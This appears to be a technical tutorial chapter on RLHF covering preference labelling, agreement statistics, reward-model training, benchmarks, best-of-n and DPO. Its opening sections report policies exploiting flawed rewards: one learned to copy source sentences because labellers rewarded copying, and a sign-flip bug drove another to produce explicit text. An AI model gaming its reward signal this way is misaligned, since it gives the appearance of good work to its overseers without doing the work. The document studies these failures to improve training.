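Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy that learned what its labellers rewarded, which was not what the researchers wanted. They started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. In the style tasks, labellers read a passage from a book and picked the most positive or most vividly descriptive of four continuations. People preferred the continuations of a policy trained on 5,000 of these choices to the starting model's 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. Neither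 using 20,000 choices nor collecting labels during training improved the results further.

For summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, the researchers used up to 60,000 choices for each task. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. But the policy was mostly copying, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. It had learned something about what to copy, since its summaries repeated the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi". Even so, labellers slightly preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts.

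Copying did make the summaries accurate. Of the 30 Reddit summaries the researchers checked from each model, 26 from this policy were accurate, compared with 8 from a model that was trained only to imitate human summaries and often mixed up names. The researchers had instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. This doesn't fully explain why labellers rejected the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) offers another reason. Labellers wanted to work quickly and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it", so their labels rewarded copying and the policy learned to copy.

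The schedule made the problem harder to notice. Because labelling continued while the policy trained, the researchers needed each label within about 30 minutes of generating the text. The labelling vendor, Scale AI, tested its freelancers by mixing in benchmark comparisons that trusted labellers had agreed on. Scale had built these benchmarks from the starting model's output, so freelancers could tell them apart from real comparisons as the policy's writing changed. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. The researchers often discovered a fall in quality only after a run had ended.

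They put up with this because online label collection seemed to produce better summaries. Labellers preferred the online policy to an offline one on Reddit posts 71% of the time according to their paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the judges came from the same workforce that favoured copying and the results varied a lot between runs. A policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. The researchers concluded that data quality had been the limiting factor and that online collection had lowered that quality. They planned to collect labels in batches from then on.

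They also proposed an easier task for labellers, who could describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction instead of choosing the best one. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

A software bug gave the researchers a reason to listen to labellers during training as well. It reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so one run trained the policy to write fluent text that labellers would like least. The instructions told labellers to reject sexually explicit continuations, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocuous. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop training.

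### Batches and closer contact

Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, spent much more effort on the labelling the following year. They compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few hired labellers before writing the instructions. During paid training, new labellers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed. Labellers earned an hourly wage, so they had less reason to rush than if they had been paid per comparison.

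Before reading a post, each labeller wrote down what they understood from the summaries alone, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story could easily miss. The researchers collected labels in batches, which gave them time to examine the answers before training on them. They discussed difficult cases with labellers through a shared chat room, office hours and video calls. Most batches also included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. Labellers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant over time; a shift would have suggested that their standards were changing.

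In 2019, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, simple copying did poorly with the new labellers, but the researchers had also filtered the posts and shortened the summaries, so the labelling may not explain all of the change. For news articles, labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries, and this time the researchers checked and mostly agreed with them. Some of the 2019 news labels that looked bad may therefore have been right, because the reference summaries were weak.

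On summaries from the supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Labellers' agreement with researchers varied with the labellers' proficiency and the summaries being compared, from about 65% when the least proficient labellers compared two summaries from the same RLHF policy to about 85% when the most proficient compared a supervised model's summary with the human-written one. A project's agreement rate can therefore fall during training because the comparisons have become harder, even if the labellers haven't changed.

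### How to read an agreement rate

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each labeller finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 73% implies that $p$ is about 0.84. Two labellers can therefore each be right about five times out of six and still disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons. A majority vote of three labellers is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or about 0.93.

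Stiennon and colleagues' data provide a check on this model. On comparisons with enough shared labels, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. If labellers and researchers were equally accurate, $p$ would be 0.83, and the majority of three labellers should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the measured 77%. If all the disagreement had come from comparisons where everyone chose at random, voting would have left the rate at 72%. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably error that more labels could correct. The researchers' agreement with each other also rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, although people sometimes give way in a discussion without changing their minds.

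The calculation fails when people have different tastes. Suppose 84% of people like detailed summaries, 16% like short ones and nobody makes a mistake. Two people picked at random will again agree 73% of the time, but a majority vote corrects no errors and discards the minority's preference. Asking the same people again can distinguish differences of taste from random errors. People with settled tastes will repeat nearly all their choices, while people who make random errors will disagree with themselves about as often as with others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their earlier choices only 68% of the time. Differences of taste can't explain that, although with 75 comparisons the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

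Agreement also fails as a measure of label quality when labellers share a mistake, because taking the same shortcut makes them agree more. The table below corrects older agreement figures for chance so that they can be compared, using $\kappa = (A - A_c)/(1 - A_c)$, where $A$ is the observed agreement and $A_c$ is the agreement that random choices would produce. I take $A_c$ as 50% for two options and 25% for four. After correction, 61% agreement on a four-way choice is slightly better than 73% on a two-way choice.

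| Labels | Who agreed | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive style | Two labellers | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Author and labeller | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| | Two authors | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two labellers | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| | Author and labeller | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two authors | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
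| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labellers | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Researcher and labeller | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened labellers | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two unscreened labellers | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |

If authors and labellers had the same standard and made independent errors, the corrected agreement between an author and a labeller would be the geometric mean of the corrected agreement among authors and that among labellers. The expected raw agreement would then be 47% for the style task, close to the measured 44%, and about 52% for Reddit summaries, where the measured figure was only 38%. The labellers agreed with each other more than with the authors, as would happen if they shared a shortcut.

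This comparison uses a sample of 100 queries and has a standard error of about five points. In their main text, Ziegler and colleagues give 38% for style and 46% for summaries as the agreement between authors and labellers, but in their appendix they give these figures for pairs of labellers. The table follows the appendix, which lists all three kinds of agreement with their errors. In both versions, the authors agreed with each other far more often than with the labellers.

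Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can be low even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly all their answers are the same. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test items were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, yet kappa was zero, because an annotator who accepts everything would have agreed just as often without reading the items. Such a result doesn't show whether either annotator would recognise a bad pair.

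Cleaning the data first can also produce high agreement figures. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. Before calculating it, they kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely. Selecting similar labels can produce agreement even when the choices are random. If five people each toss a coin, at least three will always get the same side. The 0.89 therefore describes the cleaned dataset and can't show how often two labellers would agree on a new comparison.

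*Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives much lower figures for individual annotations, with a kappa of 0.39 on NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer2 dataset and 0.27 on the MultiPref dataset. The HelpSteer2 preferences came from differences between scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the choices in HelpSteer3-Preference. To find pairs on which people may really want different things, the paper selects those where annotators chose different responses and excludes cases where every preference was slight or a tie.

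Cleaning preference labels also costs money. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement was low at first, and that the researchers and their vendor eventually excluded about half of all annotations. The agreement rate before cleaning and the share of labels discarded are therefore useful for comparing datasets, but they are often missing. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

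### Three labels on one pair or one label on three pairs

A team that pays three people to read a post and compare two summaries can give them all the same pair and take a majority vote, or give each person a different pair. Labelling different pairs is more useful under the standard theory of learning from randomly flipped labels, in which a label with accuracy $p$ is worth about $(2p-1)^2$ of a perfect label. At 84% accuracy this is 0.46, so three separately labelled pairs are worth about 1.4 perfect labels. A majority vote on one pair has an accuracy of 93% and is worth about 0.74. Different pairs are still better when labellers are less accurate, because a vote among three is never worth more than 2.25 single labels.

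This calculation supports Stiennon and colleagues' decision to collect mostly single labels. They also found that leaving out workers with lower agreement rates didn't make the reward model more accurate. But the calculation assumes that errors are random and that new pairs are easy to get. If labellers share a preference for copied sentences, extra labels, whether on the same pairs or new ones, will only teach the reward model that preference more reliably. Good pairs may also be scarce when prompts need expert attention. That may be one reason Wang and colleagues collected so many repeat labels, retaining over 121,000 on 40,476 pairs.

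Repeated labels are more useful for testing. At this accuracy, even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of single labels, and a worse model might look almost as good. Using the majority of three labels raises the perfect model's match rate to 93%.

For the summariser, the 20,000 judgments could include 1,000 for calibration, 3,000 for a test set of 1,000 pairs with three labels each, and 800 for the final comparison of policies. That leaves 15,200 pairs with one label each for training the reward model. The person running the project should also label a few hundred of the test pairs without seeing the hired labellers' answers, then check the disagreements for a pattern such as a preference for copied sentences.

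## Training and checking the reward model

The person building the summariser now has 15,200 training pairs, each with a post, two summaries and a record of which summary the labeller chose. They fit a reward model to these pairs by supervised learning. The model has to give each summary a score, but the labels contain only choices, so training adjusts the model until its scores make those choices likely.

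### From choices to scores

A language model's last layer turns its internal representation of the text so far into one number for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, an engineer replaces that layer with a *linear head*, which computes a weighted sum of the representation to give a single number, the score. The model takes the post followed by the summary as input, and the head uses the representation at the final token because only that one covers the whole text. Lambert describes this as the most common design. Stiennon and colleagues gave the head random initial weights, so its first scores were meaningless, but they took the rest of the network from their supervised summariser, which had already been trained on posts and summaries.

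The Bradley-Terry model connects scores with choices. For a prompt $x$, it gives the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a larger difference gives a more confident prediction. If $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ is the other one, the loss is

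$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss used to train any yes-or-no classifier, applied to the difference between two scores.

Suppose the model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 69%. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the labeller chose A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the labeller misread the post and chose B. A label's effect on the weights is proportional to the derivative of the loss with respect to the score difference. The size of that derivative is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the reversed one. The wrong label therefore has more than twice the effect, in the opposite direction.

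When the reward model already ranks a pair correctly, a reversed label produces a larger gradient than a correct one, and the gap grows as the model becomes more confident. At a score difference of 3, the gradient with respect to that difference has a magnitude of 0.95 for a reversed label and 0.05 for a correct one. A few wrong labels on easy pairs can therefore have a large effect on training, which noise-robust losses are designed to limit.

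Disagreement between labellers also determines how far apart the scores end up. If 70 out of 100 labellers choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is higher than B's by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If labellers choose the better summary 84% of the time, as estimated in the previous section, the best difference is about 1.66. Less careful labelling therefore brings scores closer together, which in practice strengthens the KL penalty, because halving every score changes the best policy in the same way as doubling $\beta$.

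The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response to a prompt has a score on a single scale. If labellers prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it predicts that they will prefer A to C 84% of the time. Real labellers might even prefer C to A, if that comparison draws their attention to a different quality. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also studies a more general model that predicts the result of each comparison directly and allows such cycles. The usual RLHF pipeline keeps the single scale because PPO needs a score for each individual response.

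### Rankings and strength of preference

A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, because pairing each response with the $K-1$ others counts every pair twice. These pairs aren't independent. Four responses give six pairs, and six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but four responses can be ranked in only 24 orders. Nine responses give 36 pairs, but the ranking holds at most about as much information as 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no answers.

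Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from one prompt together, so they could score each response once instead of once for every pair it appears in. With nine responses, that is 9 scores instead of 72. They also divided the loss by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine ranked responses didn't count six times as much as a prompt with four. The Plackett-Luce model is an alternative to splitting the ranking into pairs. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. With two responses, it is identical to Bradley-Terry.

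The plain loss does not depend on how strongly a labeller preferred the winner. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to include this. The developers of Llama 2 subtracted a margin, which could be as large as 3 for a strong preference, from the score difference. With a margin of 3, the difference of 0.8 in the example has a loss of 2.31 instead of 0.37, so training pushes the scores much further apart. Other teams multiply the loss for strong preferences, or replace the label with a probability, such as 95% for a strong preference and 65% for a negligible one.

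All these methods require someone to choose the numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the thresholds that separate "slightly better" from "better" along with the scores. Their models predicted the strength of preference to within one step about 85% of the time, and matched or beat the hand-tuned methods on several benchmarks. But according to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because its benefit had shrunk at larger scale. The plain loss is a reasonable first choice for the summariser, provided the dataset keeps the strength ratings.

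Most teams train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting, but one pass may not always be best. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with different settings and listed the best one for each of 18 combinations of starting model and data. Eight of those 18 models were trained on the data twice.

### Scores are comparable only within a prompt

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 6.2 and 5.4, with the same prediction and the same loss. Every label compares two summaries of one post, so the reward model could add 5 to the score of every summary of that post, and nothing to summaries of other posts, without changing the loss on any label. The labels therefore determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. A summary with a score of 1.2 isn't necessarily better than a summary of another post with a score of 0.8, so raw scores aren't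 a reliable way to find the posts that the policy summarises badly.

Stiennon and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with responses their labellers had written. The shift is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't remove differences in scores between prompts. These differences don't change which policy is best, because the policy can't choose its prompts, but they make the policy gradient noisier when the baseline is an average over different prompts. Using the average score of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline removes this noise.

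### What becomes supervised learning

A reward model turns the part of online RL that involves people into supervised learning. Their judgments become a stored dataset, which a team can use to train a second reward model from a different starting model. The team can also check the labels for a preference for copied sentences, or retrain without one labeller's data and see what changes.

A stored dataset also lets developers test the reward model on pairs it hasn't seen, as long as the split keeps related pairs together. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so nobody whose prompts were in the training data also appeared in the test data. For the summariser, all pairs about one post, and preferably all posts by one person, should go into the same part. Otherwise the reward model could do well on the test because it had already seen the same story.

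Training the policy is still reinforcement learning, because the reward model scores outputs but doesn't supply correct ones. The policy still needs many episodes, but they now require computing time instead of paid human rating. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days) to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

In ordinary supervised learning, a model is usually applied to new examples from roughly the same source as its training data. Policy training changes the source of the responses that the reward model scores, making high-scoring responses more common, including those whose scores are too high by mistake. An accuracy of 75% on pairs from the starting model is therefore an estimate for the first batch of policy training, and it becomes less reliable with every update.

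A reward model can be used to train a policy without online RL. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from a starting model and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring response with another chosen at random by rank. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to these pairs, which trains a policy on preference labels with a supervised loss. With this procedure, however, the policy learns only from responses that the starting model wrote. Standard RLHF still uses reinforcement learning, and the reward model makes it practical.

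### How many labels are enough

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons (2023)* judges a reward model by how well a policy trained on it performs. The theory of sample complexity takes the same approach and asks how many comparisons it takes to get a policy close to the best one. Wu and colleagues prove that with offline label collection and a KL penalty, the number of comparisons $n$ needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible value of the objective grows as

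$$n = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With the KL penalty, halving the shortfall $\varepsilon$ takes about twice as many labels. Without the penalty, the number of labels reinforcement learning needs generally grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many.

The penalty helps because it makes the best policy spread its probability over many responses. A small error in the scores then shifts the probabilities only slightly, and the lost value is proportional to the squared error, which shrinks as $1/n$. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response, so a small error can make it switch to a worse one. The lost value is then proportional to the error itself, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

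The proof assumes that one of the candidate models describes people's preferences exactly and that the labelled data cover the kinds of response the best policy would give. The constants can also be enormous. When labels are collected during training and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound by Wu and colleagues includes a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. The theory shows how the number of labels needed grows as the target becomes stricter, but not whether 15,200 pairs are enough.

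Measured curves are more useful for planning. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. At the wages and reading times used earlier, another 15,200 comparisons would cost between $1,900 and $22,800. Doubling the model's size needs no more labels and should improve accuracy more, so it is worth trying first. But Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, and used one with 6 billion instead.

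*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization (2026)* covers a much wider range, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels and acted as the true standard, and the models trained on those labels had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The paper compares a formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, with other formulas for the effect of more data. $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows slowly, by only 3.5% when $M$ doubles from 15,200. However, the experiment used 300 comparisons for every prompt, so the largest dataset covered only 1,000 prompts. The summariser has one comparison for each pair, usually on a new post, so its curve may look quite different.

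More data also helps with some kinds of judgment more than others. *WorldPM (2025)* trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million preference pairs from public forums. More data and larger models consistently improved detection of deliberately misleading answers. Judgments with a definite right answer improved in the larger models, while subjective preferences showed no trend. Additional labels may therefore help a reward model spot an invented name in a summary more than they help it predict which style a labeller likes. Training on the forum data first also improved results on human preference datasets with as few as 7,000 examples, so it could suit a project with 15,200 pairs.

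### Checking accuracy against noisy labels

Label noise limits how high held-out accuracy can go. Suppose the reward model picks the better response with probability $a$, a labeller does so with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The reward model then matches the label with probability

$$M = ap + (1-a)(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.84$ and $a = 1$, this gives the 84% ceiling from the previous section. A reward model that matches 73% of labels, the rate at which such labellers agree with each other, would be right about 84% of the time. A reward model that matches labels at the agreement rate is therefore as accurate as one labeller, and a better one can exceed that rate. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues had an accuracy within half a percentage point of the labellers' agreement rate. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues came just as close on news articles, with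 66.5% accuracy and 66.9% agreement, although it was trained only on summaries of Reddit posts.

The formula fails if labellers share a mistaken preference, because a reward model that has learned the same preference will look excellent. The pairs that the project lead labelled independently are a better test for shared mistakes.

An accuracy of 75% on a test set of 1,000 pairs has a sampling margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the expected gain from doubling the training data could easily go unnoticed. Comparing two reward models on the same pairs and looking only at those where they disagree works better. If they disagree on 100 pairs, one model has to be right on about 60 of them before chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

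### Calibration, length and new responses

A reward model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. Among test pairs where it predicts a 69% preference, labellers should choose the favoured summary about 69% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the score difference should be about 0.4 instead of 0.8. If other pairs show the same pattern, dividing every score by two will correct the calibration. This doesn't change accuracy, because every summary keeps its rank, but it does change policy training, because the uncorrected scores would have made the KL penalty half as strong relative to the reward as intended.

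High overall accuracy can also hide a bias towards longer text. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits, then tested whether their reward models preferred the edited versions. The larger model did so 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people (84.1%). In 97.2% of cases, it also preferred the original to a version that swapped the people in the story. But when an improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

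This kind of bias can affect the policy. In *Nemotron-Cascade (2025)*, a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to make the policy's responses longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable and gave better results in general conversation. For the summariser, a simple test for length bias is to measure the reward model's accuracy separately on pairs where labellers chose the longer summary and pairs where they chose the shorter one. The same test works for copying if the pairs are split by whether labellers chose the summary that copied more or the one that copied less.

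Accuracy on the current policy's responses is the hardest to measure in advance, because those responses don't exist yet. On pairs of summaries from policies trained with human feedback, the reward models of Stiennon and colleagues matched labellers' choices 62% of the time. This is better than chance, but people also agree less about such pairs, so it is hard to tell how much higher the figure could have been. The person with 3,000 test labels could keep 900 until policy training has begun, then use them to put three labels on each of 300 new pairs and measure both the reward model's accuracy and the labellers' agreement. The margin of error would be five or six points, so the person could detect only a large fall in accuracy.

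### RewardBench 2 and later benchmarks

Public benchmarks are another way to check a reward model, and they require no new labels. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses and succeeds if the correct one gets the highest score, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

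A sixth part, Ties, uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every correct answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the differences among the correct answers. In policy training, a reward model that scores "red" well above "green" will train the policy to always say "red".

Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The highest average was 84.1%, from a specialised model with 8 billion parameters. Two general-purpose models of 2025, acting as judges, scored 79.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 76.5% (Claude Opus 4). The specialised model scored only 66.3% on precise instructions. These figures aren't comparable with accuracy on pairs, because the model has to find the best of four responses. If errors were independent, doing that 84% of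 the time would require about 94% accuracy on each pair.

Scores are lower when measured against human votes than on RewardBench 2. Frick and colleagues used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The best performer, a group of language models judging together, agreed with 68.6% of the votes. Many RewardBench 2 questions have answers that can be checked, whereas votes also reflect users' tastes and mistakes.

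Malik and colleagues tested whether these benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model will be. They first used 113 reward models for best-of-n, which means sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. With 16 responses per prompt, benchmark scores and best-of-n results had a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones.

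Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped the policy. This happened when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even if those differed only in how the same original Llama model had been trained further. Results also fell when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompt from the policy. Malik and colleagues recommend copying a good reward model's training recipe instead of downloading the model. Starting both the reward model and the policy from the supervised summariser, as Stiennon and colleagues did, avoids the mismatch between starting models.

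In the most direct test with people, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models in the DPO procedure described above and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. If Arena scores follow the usual scale for such ratings, the best policy would beat the starting model in about 55% of votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model, but within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

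Accuracy on human preferences predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted them slightly better than its average score did, perhaps because policy training can exploit any weakness. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. But with only nine reward models, the true value of the 0.77 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95.

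Later benchmarks cover narrower tasks. *ToolRM (2025)* tests whether reward models recognise correct calls to software tools, and *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment (2025)* tests cultural knowledge in several languages. The table compares their results with those above. GRPO trains a policy using the average reward of several attempts at the same prompt as its baseline.

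| Benchmark | Reward models | How they were used | Correlation with results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Tool calls, *ToolRM* | 11 | Best of 32 | 0.84 on average |
| Human preferences, Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Cultural awareness, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | 17 | GRPO | Above 0.77 |
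| M-RewardBench, an earlier multilingual benchmark, tested in the same paper | 17 | GRPO | Below 0.32 in size |

Best-of-n is easier to predict because all the responses come from the starting model. The higher figures also come from papers that introduce their own benchmarks and usually test them on closely related tasks. *Personalized RewardBench (2026)* tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its rank correlation with PPO results was only 0.37, though this was higher than for the two benchmarks it was compared with. The published values suggest that it ranked just six reward models, and with so few, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

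Accuracy may be a poor guide to policy quality partly because reward models can match labels for the wrong reasons. *R-Align (2026)* studies reward models that write an explanation before choosing a response. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the policies they were used to train, compared with 0.95 for a score that also checked the explanation. However, the accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow makes any correlation hard to detect. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, which affects how quickly a policy learns from them.

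A public benchmark can help to rule out a poor starting model, but it can't replace a test on summaries. A small best-of-n trial is the cheapest way to test how well the reward model chooses between summaries. The project lead could generate 16 summaries for each of 400 new posts and have labellers compare the highest-scoring summary with one picked at random. If labellers truly prefer the reward model's choice 57% of the time, 400 comparisons would give about an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If labellers show no preference, there is little reason to start policy training with that reward model.

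## Training the policy on the reward model's scores

If labellers prefer the reward model's picks in the best-of-n trial, the simplest next step is to run the same procedure for every user. The starting model writes 16 summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This avoids training a policy, but the model has to write 16 summaries of each post instead of one. The alternatives use more computation during training so that the finished model can write a good summary at the first attempt.

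### Best-of-n and fine-tuning on the winners

Best-of-n gives each possible summary a probability, so it is itself a policy, and it has a definite KL divergence from the starting model. For a given post, let $u$ be the probability that a random summary from the starting model scores no higher than the chosen one. For a single random summary, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $n$, the density of $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$, so choosing the best multiplies a summary's probability by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor:

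$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this comes to about 1.84 nats (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural).

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a prompt has just two equally likely responses, best-of-n can never move further than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. The error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely response, so the formula is very close for summaries. With 16 samples and no summary more likely than 1 in 100,000, the error is below 0.005 nats.

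The divergence grows slowly with $n$. A thousand samples give about 5.9 nats, and reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000. Ziegler and colleagues let their positive-text policy move 10 nats from the starting model, and best-of-n is an impractical replacement for training when the change has to be that large. It works well for smaller changes. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n won more comparisons than RL at the same KL divergence.

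They also proved that, judged by the reward model's scores, best-of-n can beat a single sample from the starting model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 94% for $n = 16$. If the starting model writes a seventeenth summary, that summary has a 1 in 17 chance of scoring highest. People will prefer the chosen summary less often than this limit, because the reward model makes mistakes.

Fine-tuning on the best samples moves the cost of selection into training. The team generates $n$ summaries of each training post, keeps the highest-scoring one, $y_{\text{best}}$, and trains the policy to reproduce it with the ordinary supervised loss:

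$$L = -\log \pi(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)$$

For 10,000 posts and $n = 16$, this takes 160,000 generated summaries and one pass of supervised training. Meta used best-of-n samples in this way when it trained Llama 2. The 15 rejected summaries for each post are not used in the loss, and the policy can at most learn to imitate best-of-16. To improve it further, the team has to generate new summaries from the improved policy and repeat the process.

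### Direct preference optimisation

DPO trains the policy on the preference labels without a separate reward model. Its derivation begins with the objective from the first section, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's score. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues, who published DPO in 2023, rearranged the formula to get the score from the policy, $r = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*}{\rho} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Each label compares two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference between their scores. The Bradley-Terry loss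 then becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The policy is now also a reward model, with $\beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$ as its score. Researchers call this an *implicit* reward model. They call a reward model with its own output layer an *explicit* reward model.

At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and labellers choose the better summary 84% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.66. To match that rate, the policy has to make the chosen summary about 16 million times more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start. If both summaries have 48 tokens, this takes an average change of only 19% in the probability of each token.

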